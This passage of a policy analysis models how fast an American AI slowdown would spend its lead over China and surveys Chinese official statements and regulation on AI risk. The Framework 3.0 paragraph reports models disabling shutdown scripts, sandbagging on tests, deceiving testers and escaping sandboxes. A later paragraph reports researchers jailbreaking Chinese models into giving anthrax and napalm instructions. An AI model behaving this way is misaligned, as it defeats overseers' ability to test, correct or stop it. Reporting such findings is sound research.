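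### How fast a slowdown would spend the lead

Let *L* be the lead in months. Let *r* be the allies' speed during the slowdown and *s* China's speed, both as fractions of the frontier's former speed. After *T* months, the allies have made *rT* months' worth of progress and China has made *sT*. China catches up when it has gained the whole lead, so *sT* − *rT* = *L*, which gives

*T* = *L* / (*s* − *r*)

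Suppose the United States and its allies lead China by six months. If they stop completely and China keeps advancing at the frontier's former speed, China catches up in six months. If they stop and China slows to half that speed, it catches up in 12 months. If the allies continue at half that speed and China at three quarters, China gains a quarter of a month each month and catches up in 24 months. If China advances no faster than the allies, it never catches up.

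The table gives the number of months before China catches up under each of these assumptions, for leads of different lengths.

| Lead | Allies stop, China at full speed | Allies stop, China at half speed | Allies at half speed, China at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

A long slowdown does not necessarily gain much time for safety research. If the United States and its allies spend 24 months at half speed, they still make 12 months' worth of progress, so they reach a dangerous level of capability only 12 months later than they would have. In general, spending *T* months at a fraction *r* of full speed delays them by (1 − *r*) × *T* months. If China continues at full speed, the delay by the time it catches up always equals the allies' initial lead, *L*, whatever their speed. With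 a six-month lead, they could stop for six months or go at half speed for a year, and either way they would gain six months before China caught up.

Anthropic's policy paper on China, *2028* (2026), claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. That would cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants, even if China did not slow down. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, and most estimates still put the lead in late 2026 well below 12 months.

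The allies' speed, *r*, is the speed of their fastest developer. If one American company stops and another carries on at the frontier, *r* stays at about 1 and the lead over China hardly changes.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training. He said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable, and that it would wait longer if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that he called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident had prompted it.

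If all American developers had stopped for six weeks and China had not, they would have lost about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a 12-month one. But only Anthropic delayed anything. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so the allies' speed as a group barely changed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic in its competition with OpenAI and Google, but it had very little effect on America's competition with China.

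Even Anthropic did not stop completely. Its smaller research projects continued, and Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei said in a footnote that they would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI may develop. The group calculates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but it suggests that the delay used up between 1% and 2% of a six-month lead, if any.

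Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, before the essay appeared. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can reasonably believe there was a delay, but they cannot measure it.

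A rule that slowed all American companies would shrink the lead more. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If China were not delayed, the rule would use up a third of a six-month lead by the first milestone and most of it by the second. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

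### What Chinese developers gain by following

China's speed is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because Chinese companies have always had a leader to follow. They have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the American frontier since 2023, so they have advanced at about the same speed. UK AISI's figures suggest they have advanced faster on cyber tasks. The midpoint of its estimate of the gap fell by about two and a half months over roughly a year, which means Chinese models made about 14 and a half months of American progress in 12.

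Distillation is the most disputed way Chinese developers benefit from American models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies commonly use distillation, and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the industry.

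The ministry's point about common practice is more a defence of distillation than a denial, although Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to it. Neither government has shown how much difference distillation makes. The evidence from Kimi K3 suggests that it plays a limited part. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the model's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to*. thezvi agrees that Moonshot distilled Claude and that this falls far short of explaining the model's results. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and its size accounts for many of its gains.

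Chinese developers also learn from published research and from seeing which ideas work. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Even when a leader keeps the details secret, followers learn from its success where to put their effort, and they don't have to repeat the experiments that failed.

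Suppose that half of China's progress comes from its own work and half from following the allies. China's speed is then 0.5 + 0.5*r*. If the allies stop, China drops to half speed, and if they go at half speed, China drops to three quarters. The last two columns of the table use these speeds, so both can describe the same China. With a six-month lead, the allies gain 12 months for safety research in both cases. More generally, the time gained is the lead divided by the share of progress that China makes on its own. With a six-month lead, the allies would gain eight months if that share is three quarters and 24 months if it is a quarter.

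This assumes that China slows as soon as the allies do, which is probably too hopeful. A pause on training leaves existing models in use, so Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they matched them. China might take six months at full speed to catch up and only then drop to half speed. Building a six-month lead of its own would take another 12 months, for a total of 18 months from the start of the pause.

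American companies could make it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models. Tom's Hardware reports that in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and that developers now obscure their models' intermediate reasoning, which is valuable for training a rival model. If these defences work, China will slow down somewhat even without a pause, and the American lead will grow.

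### How much compute China would have

Without a leader to follow, Chinese developers would need to run more of their own experiments, which take chips. Anthropic argues in its policy paper that a country with more compute trains larger models and also discovers more efficient methods, so its advantage grows over time. The paper's evidence includes statements by executives at top Chinese laboratories that a shortage of compute may leave China further behind. One executive, at a large cloud company, called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

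There is no neutral count of each country's compute. A White House report puts 74% of the world's total in the United States, which leaves at most 26% for China, so America has at least 2.8 times as much. Anthropic cites a study with a much higher ratio, about 11 to one, but that is a forecast of America's advantage if it tightened restrictions on Chinese access. A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it, since a Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country.

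China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic expects Huawei's output to remain a small fraction of Nvidia's. Huawei is preparing a chip, the Ascend 950DT, that can do 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 × 10¹⁵ for running models, so Huawei would need about 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's at peak speed. China also struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. DeepSeek is nevertheless moving its software to Huawei's chips. In testimony to a House committee in 2026, Kyle Chan described a national effort that covers everything from chips to applications. Such an effort would matter more in a pause of several years than in one of six months.

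Chinese companies have made up for some of the shortage by renting chips abroad, which Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says they can do easily. The United States began to restrict these rentals in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on overseas rentals on 16 November, and a week later put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia now have spare capacity, which Chinese developers would presumably rent again if Washington relaxed the rule.

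American policy could also speed China up. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, enough to fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 chips each. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. An administration that paused American developers while allowing sales on this scale would raise *s* as it lowered *r*, and use up the lead much faster.

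Moonshot's Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese developers can keep following the frontier with fewer chips, though whether they could lead with fewer chips is untested. SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor" to reach the frontier, and days later Moonshot, with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Patel gave much of the credit to a small and very talented team whose research made up for a lot of the missing compute. Kimi K3 still did not reach the frontier, and thezvi notes that its provisional score on the Epoch index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

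Chan adds that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI that improves industry and public services, and are not aiming for AI as general as human intelligence. If so, they might use their scarce chips to run existing models in factories and hospitals instead of making a costly attempt to build more advanced ones. They could change their minds if an American pause gave them a chance to take the lead.

### If AI speeds up the research

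Recursive self-improvement could shorten all these periods. The formula compares China's speed with the frontier's former speed, so *s* can be greater than 1. If Chinese models did enough of the research for China to progress at twice the frontier's former speed, China would close a six-month lead three months into a complete American stop. Chinese developers already say, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, that their models are accelerating their research. But automated researchers need chips to run on and for their experiments, so a shortage of compute would limit this acceleration in China.

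A lead of a given number of months is also a larger capability gap when progress is fast. thezvi wrote of Kimi K3 that Chinese models are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI measures frontier progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which makes a six-month lead equal to 7 points. At the 6 points a year it gives for models without that kind of reasoning, the same lead would be 3 points. If self-improvement sped up progress further, the allies would lose more of their capability lead over China with each month they waited.

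Some of this self-improvement could continue in America during a pause. If a rule stopped only large training runs, American companies could still use their existing models to find better methods, and would train faster once the pause ended. Because they would still make some progress during the pause, China would take longer to catch up, but the pause would also achieve less. This is why Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay is so small.

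How much time is needed depends on how hard the safety problem is. Lifland doubts that Amodei's extra year or two would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. With a six-month lead, the United States and its allies could stop completely for five years without being overtaken only if China advanced at no more than a tenth of the frontier's former speed. Tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation might halve China's speed, but they are very unlikely to cut it by nine tenths unless the Chinese government also decides to slow down.

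## What the Chinese government has said about AI risk

Chinese officials have said since 2023 that people must keep AI under control, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the danger of losing that control. In its main statements on AI, the government has neither endorsed a pause nor ruled one out. People who expect China to join an agreement quote the warnings, while those who expect it to refuse quote the complaints about American restrictions, often from the same documents.

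### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for governing AI internationally, on 18 October 2023. He was speaking at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing for China's partners in trade and infrastructure (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Days later, China sent the document to the UN Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2023) has a short introduction and eleven proposals. Almost all the proposals begin with "We should", and none has a deadline or a penalty.

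In the introduction, the ministry writes that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Chinese officials were still using the second phrase in 2026. Equal emphasis fits badly with a pause, which puts security ahead of development for a time. It fits better with pacing.

The ministry wants companies and laboratories to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Taken literally, this would forbid developers from building any system they could not guarantee to control. But the ministry does not draw that conclusion or explain what a developer should do when control is in doubt. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies also notes, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or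 a preference for domestic technology.

The ministry also proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", under which governments would manage each tier of AI differently. A government with such a system could pause AI by forbidding any training in the top tier, but the Initiative doesn't define the tiers or prohibit any of them. On verification, it goes no further than asking for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The ministry doesn't name a reviewer, and it asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so each government would presumably review its own developers.

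China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits it only to discussions, and leaves open whether the institution could set limits or send inspectors. The ministry also wants "consensus-based decision-making" and a "gradual approach". A body that worked by consensus could adopt a pause only if the United States and China both agreed, and would probably react too slowly to a sudden jump in what AI can do.

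The proposal on equality would be the hardest for a pause to satisfy. The ministry writes that all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Whether a pause respected that right would depend on its design. If every country stopped training on the same day, the United States would keep its lead of six to eight months throughout the pause. If the United States and China instead agreed to cap models at the level of the best American ones, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the cap. Beijing could much more easily defend the cap as equal treatment. If the allies paused among themselves and used their control of the chip supply to hold China back, they would violate the principle outright.

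In the same proposal, the ministry opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry doesn't name a country, but it is obviously targeting American export controls. Amodei wants the democracies to tighten those controls while seeking China's cooperation on pacing, so his plan contradicts a principle Beijing published almost three years before his essay. The ministry also encourages countries to share AI on open-source terms, which would make a later pause harder to enforce.

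The other proposals cover matters such as privacy, discrimination and misuse by terrorists. The ministry singles out the major powers only once, in one of these proposals, where it asks them to be "prudent and responsible" in developing military AI.

### From the "stop button" to "loss of control"

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, used stronger language about control three months before the Initiative. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) told the Security Council that the world must ensure "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He could have meant switching off a misbehaving system, halting the training of a dangerous one, or both. He linked the stop button to testing AI over its "entire life cycle", which would include training. But he asked only that people be able to stop, much as "Pacing the Frontier"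 did three years later.

In the same speech, Zhang came closer to calling for a limit on development when he said leading technology companies should avoid developing or using risky technologies "that may have serious negative consequences". He did not say who would decide which technologies those were. He also accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology because it wanted hegemony.

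In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, along with the United States. Hajdari describes it as the world's first international agreement on AI safety, backed by 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", as quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They also recognised that people might have unintended problems controlling advanced AI, but they accepted no inspectors or limits on training.

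Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, criticised the AI race at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" for AI under the United Nations. Ding did not say whose conduct was reckless, and he could easily have meant American efforts to stay ahead. His warning is therefore not clear support for slowing down, even though less reckless competition would probably mean slower progress.

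China published an action plan for global AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The full text, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), calls AI an "international public good". MIRI, which was looking for signs that China would cooperate, quotes only the plan's call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", which falls far short of a limit on training.

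Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference. SpaceDaily reports that he said the balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society" and announced a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation. He also raised commercial concerns. According to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*, he listed a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on exchanges of talent among the world's challenges, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

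A year later Xi gave the keynote speech himself. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati writes that this is the first time he is known to have spoken of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. In January, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general.

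Xi listed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which a country could adopt without slowing its developers. He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", the phrase Chinese officials usually use for American technology controls. Later in the speech he called AI a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Zhang had warned in 2023 of a "runaway wild horse". Both men wanted AI kept under control, but Xi also wanted it to advance quickly, and his remark is the best evidence in these texts that China's leaders do not want to slow down.

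The table compares the texts on the points that matter most for a pause. Ding's row covers only the passage that MIRI quotes.

| Text | Loss of control | Binding limit | Inspection | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, July 2023 | Warns of "risks beyond human control" | None, but companies should avoid risky technologies | None, but wants testing over AI's whole life cycle | No, but wants a "stop button" |
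| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI must remain under human control | None | No foreign inspectors, but AI should be open to review | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recognises unintended problems of control | None | None | No |
| Ding, January 2025 | Not mentioned | None, but offers to discuss "robust rules" | None | No, but condemns "reckless competition" |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | General safety only | None | None | No |
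| Xi, July 2026 | Named directly | None, but wants a global framework | None | No, and wants "speed and stability" |

China's silence on inspection proves little, because governments seldom offer to admit inspectors before they start negotiating over what would be inspected. Its silence on slowing down is more informative, because Chinese officials knew about the idea from the beginning. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, briefed the Security Council at the same meeting as Zhang. Yet in the years that followed, officials repeatedly discussed rules, monitoring and access to technology, and did not address the pace of development.

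### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also used the July 2026 conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Hajdari reports that China is staffing it from its own ministries. At the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the Global AI Governance Initiative and called the new organization its "natural development", according to a United Nations transcript.

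The United States is not a member, so the organization could not currently run a mutual pause. Nothing in Xi's plans suggests that he wants it to. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI, in partnership with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These promises would spread the use of AI without restraining its development. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, China might use the organization to persuade other members not to host training runs that broke those limits, but it has no mandate to do so.

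Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees the organization as an attempt to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI systems. She writes in the DigiChina forum that this offer is more attractive than most, because many of those countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not build. But China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced.

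### The reply to Amodei

On 14 September 2026, after Dario Amodei published an essay that month, Reuters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for AI companies to slow frontier development. Reuters also asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Guo replied in three sentences, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He said that AI was consequential for all humanity, that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development", and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. He did not mention the pace of development.

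Some journalists nevertheless reported a refusal. NDTV Profit wrote that China had "pushed back against calls to slow" AI development. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Associated Press presented the reply as an objection to Amodei's call to curb China's capabilities. That fits Guo's words better, since Beijing would see a plan to deny China advanced chips as confrontation whether or not it came with a slowdown. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also sharpened the reply in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) by moving the criticism from Guo's last sentence to the headline and the opening line.

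The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from the state-run newspaper Global Times, not from the ministry. In an editorial published the day before Guo spoke, the newspaper used the phrase and called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Editorials in a state newspaper indicate what the authorities are happy to see in print, but they don't commit the government as a spokesperson's answer does. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed the idea to Beijing.

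Stan also reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. That report may be mistaken. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry used almost the same words about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. The ministry may have repeated itself, but Stan's source is the Global Times, which could have been reusing the earlier statement.

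The same newspaper asked Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal hostile. He objected that Amodei admits pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants restrictions to slow China down. His objection is to Amodei's terms, and it would be much weaker if Washington offered equal ones. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. MIRI quotes him arguing in April 2025 that the two countries should cooperate to "address the existential risks of AI". Xiao evidently wants cooperation on the gravest risks but distrusts Amodei's version of it.

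Bloomberg then asked China's Foreign Ministry to clarify its answer about slowing down. In the written reply, included in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Guo said of the American AI industry's remarks only that he had "noted" them. He added that because AI was developing "at an incredible speed", it was all the more important to regulate AI well and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. Amodei also cites the speed of AI development and the danger of losing control of it, but he concludes that companies should slow down, while Guo asked for better regulation and safeguards.

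China's security establishment also combined concern about AI risks with a complaint about other countries. The Associated Press reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called in an article for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". A later version of the story, The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), adds that a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The accusation apparently appeared in the same article, which was probably not a response to Amodei's essay because both came out on the same day.

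An earlier episode shows how easily a comment in state media can be reported as China's official position. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 31 August that China had set conditions for talks, but the source was Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Under those conditions, the United States would first have to prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The demand for audits would be an interesting step towards verification if a ministry had made it.

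### Concern about safety or a bid for influence

According to a MIRI memo last updated on 13 October 2026, China has shown since at least 2017 that it is open to talks about governing AI internationally. The quotations support this modest claim, but a government can discuss governance for years without wanting a pause.

The memo's title also makes clear that MIRI selected the evidence to support a position. MIRI quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but stops just before his complaint about national security. It includes Zhang's stop button but not his attack on "a certain developed country". It cites the Global AI Governance Initiative's support for discussing a UN institution but omits the passages on equal rights and technological barriers. It also omits the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control, even though this would have helped MIRI's case. Five of the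 memo's thirteen entries concern a Chinese AI safety association and individual scholars, who may influence the government but cannot commit it.

Sceptics think China mainly wants influence and technology. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes Xi's speech as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Beijing is openly seeking friends outside the West, and that its promises matter to countries that fear exclusion from an AI-driven economy. She doubts China would keep those promises when they conflicted with its politics. For example, Taiwan is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, despite its calls for respecting other cultures.

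The sceptics can also point out that Chinese officials ask for access to technology far more consistently than for limits on it. Zhang, Li and Xi all objected to restrictions, as did the Initiative. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that AI governance should ensure every country's right to develop AI, and opposed using the technology "as a tool to maintain hegemony", according to China's Foreign Ministry (2025). If access is what Beijing mainly wants, it might treat a pause as something to trade for chips.

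But a government that wanted only to win over developing countries would have little reason to talk about losing control of AI. Those countries mostly want access to AI, which warnings about runaway systems don't provide. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, makes a subtler version of the sceptics' argument in the DigiChina forum. She writes that Chinese officials treated the safety of AI models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, she argues, China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

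The same change could also have a simpler cause, which is that a country has more reason to fear dangerous systems when its own developers are close to building them. Either way, Beijing would become more interested in safety rules as its companies caught up, although a government that cared only about its reputation would want rules that were visible and undemanding.

Even sincere concern might not lead China to support a pause. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share many Western safety researchers' worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", and the inherent ones may include flaws in model design. But an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before his speech, suggests a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgment and power as AI spreads. A leader with that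 worry might want strict rules on how people use AI but see no need to stop its training.

These statements give little support to the claim that China would never join a pause. None of the officials refused one, and a mutual pause could be designed to meet the demand for equal treatment. The statements give no more support to the claim that China is ready to join, because none of the officials accepted a limit on training or offered to let foreigners verify it. The Chinese position also raises a practical question for Washington. If the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

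Speeches are weak evidence of a government's intentions because it can easily make them without meaning them. Stronger evidence would be an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it was sincere. Limits on Chinese open-source models might be such an act, since Schaefer thinks the models' popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, and limits could undermine that chance. Arcesati mentions media reports that such limits may be coming, but she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or a fear of leaking know-how. Lu says China currently imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models that a pause would cover, and concentrates on the safety of the products that companies build with them.

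## What China's regulators, scientists and companies do about AI risk

Chinese regulators review AI models before release, but largely for political content, and they impose no binding requirements based on a model's capabilities. Some of China's best-known scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity, but it is unclear how much the country's leaders listen to them. Chinese companies have published very few safety tests. But since August 2026, several have delayed a model or weakened its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and these actions are better evidence of Chinese intentions than official speeches.

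### Why the cost of an act matters

A costly signal is an act that requires a government to give something up, so the government would be unlikely to take it unless it was sincere. China gives up almost nothing by publishing a list of AI risks. Requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities would take up their time and scarce chips. China would give up more by withholding a strong open-weight model, because it would lose users and influence abroad. It would give up the most by stopping a training run that might have caught up with the best American models.

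Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI for safety's sake. A willing government might have a 90% chance of publishing a warning about loss of control, and an unwilling one an 80% chance, because the warning makes it look responsible. Seeing the warning should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 53%. If a willing government had a 20% chance of withholding a powerful model and an unwilling one a 2% chance, seeing a model withheld should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

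The act is much weaker evidence if an unwilling government had another reason for it. If such a government had a 15% chance of withholding the model to keep a cyberweapon from foreigners, the estimate would rise only to 57%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that, to be strong evidence, an act must require a sacrifice and be hard to explain in any other way.

### What regulators check before release

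Developers must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. To register it, they have to train the model to follow "core socialist values" and Beijing's standard of political correctness, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. They probably also add a keyword filter. If the user or the model mentions a forbidden subject, such as Tiananmen Square, the user has to restart the conversation.

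Hajdari reports that the government's review covers safety as well as content, but not changes made after release. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

Nobody has published figures on how much of the review concerns dangerous capabilities, but outside tests suggest that little of it does. In December 2025, researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, tried to bypass the safety training of two Chinese models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that they easily got accurate instructions for making anthrax and napalm from DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max also gave detailed recipes, in response to a trick that people were using on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before the test, and it closed the researchers' accounts after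 one such prompt.

A review that closely examined weapons knowledge should have caught such an old trick. The same research group wrote a report for a Swedish government agency. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes Chinese models that steer users politically while giving them easy access to dangerous information.

Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safeguards, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state radio broadcaster CNR. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

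Regulators have gone further on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first.

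Every Chinese company that sells agents would have to spend some money and time complying with a mandatory standard, so the standard would be a stronger signal than a speech. But these rules cover how agents behave once they are built, so a government could enforce them strictly and still want its companies to train the most capable models they can.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official account of AI risk in China comes from TC260, the committee that sets the country's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, and the preface discusses recursive self-improvement. In the English text, as quoted by MIRI, TC260 sees a "self-accelerating trend" and writes that the possibility of AI outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance".

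TC260 also warns that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test. Some models broke out of their test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable.

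TC260's governing principles also address loss of control. The committee repeats the measures Xi listed in July for keeping AI under human control and calls for prompt action against risks to human survival. But in the same chapter, it makes promoting AI innovation the first task and asks for a tolerant approach to research that leaves room for mistakes.

The list of risks is broad enough to include other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the list also covers threats to state ideology and cultural diversity. Chinese and American negotiators could therefore both call for "AI safety" while the Chinese side was asking for an end to chip controls.

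The Framework does not bind anyone directly. SemiAnalysis found that it contains no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) described the first edition as non-binding guidance too. The committee's ideas can still affect what companies do later because, as OhmyNews explains, they feed into national standards and then into detailed rules for each industry.

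That process has been slow for the most serious risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the 2025 edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes the committee's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. In 2026 the committee was still proposing to study such guidelines.

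### The push to spread AI

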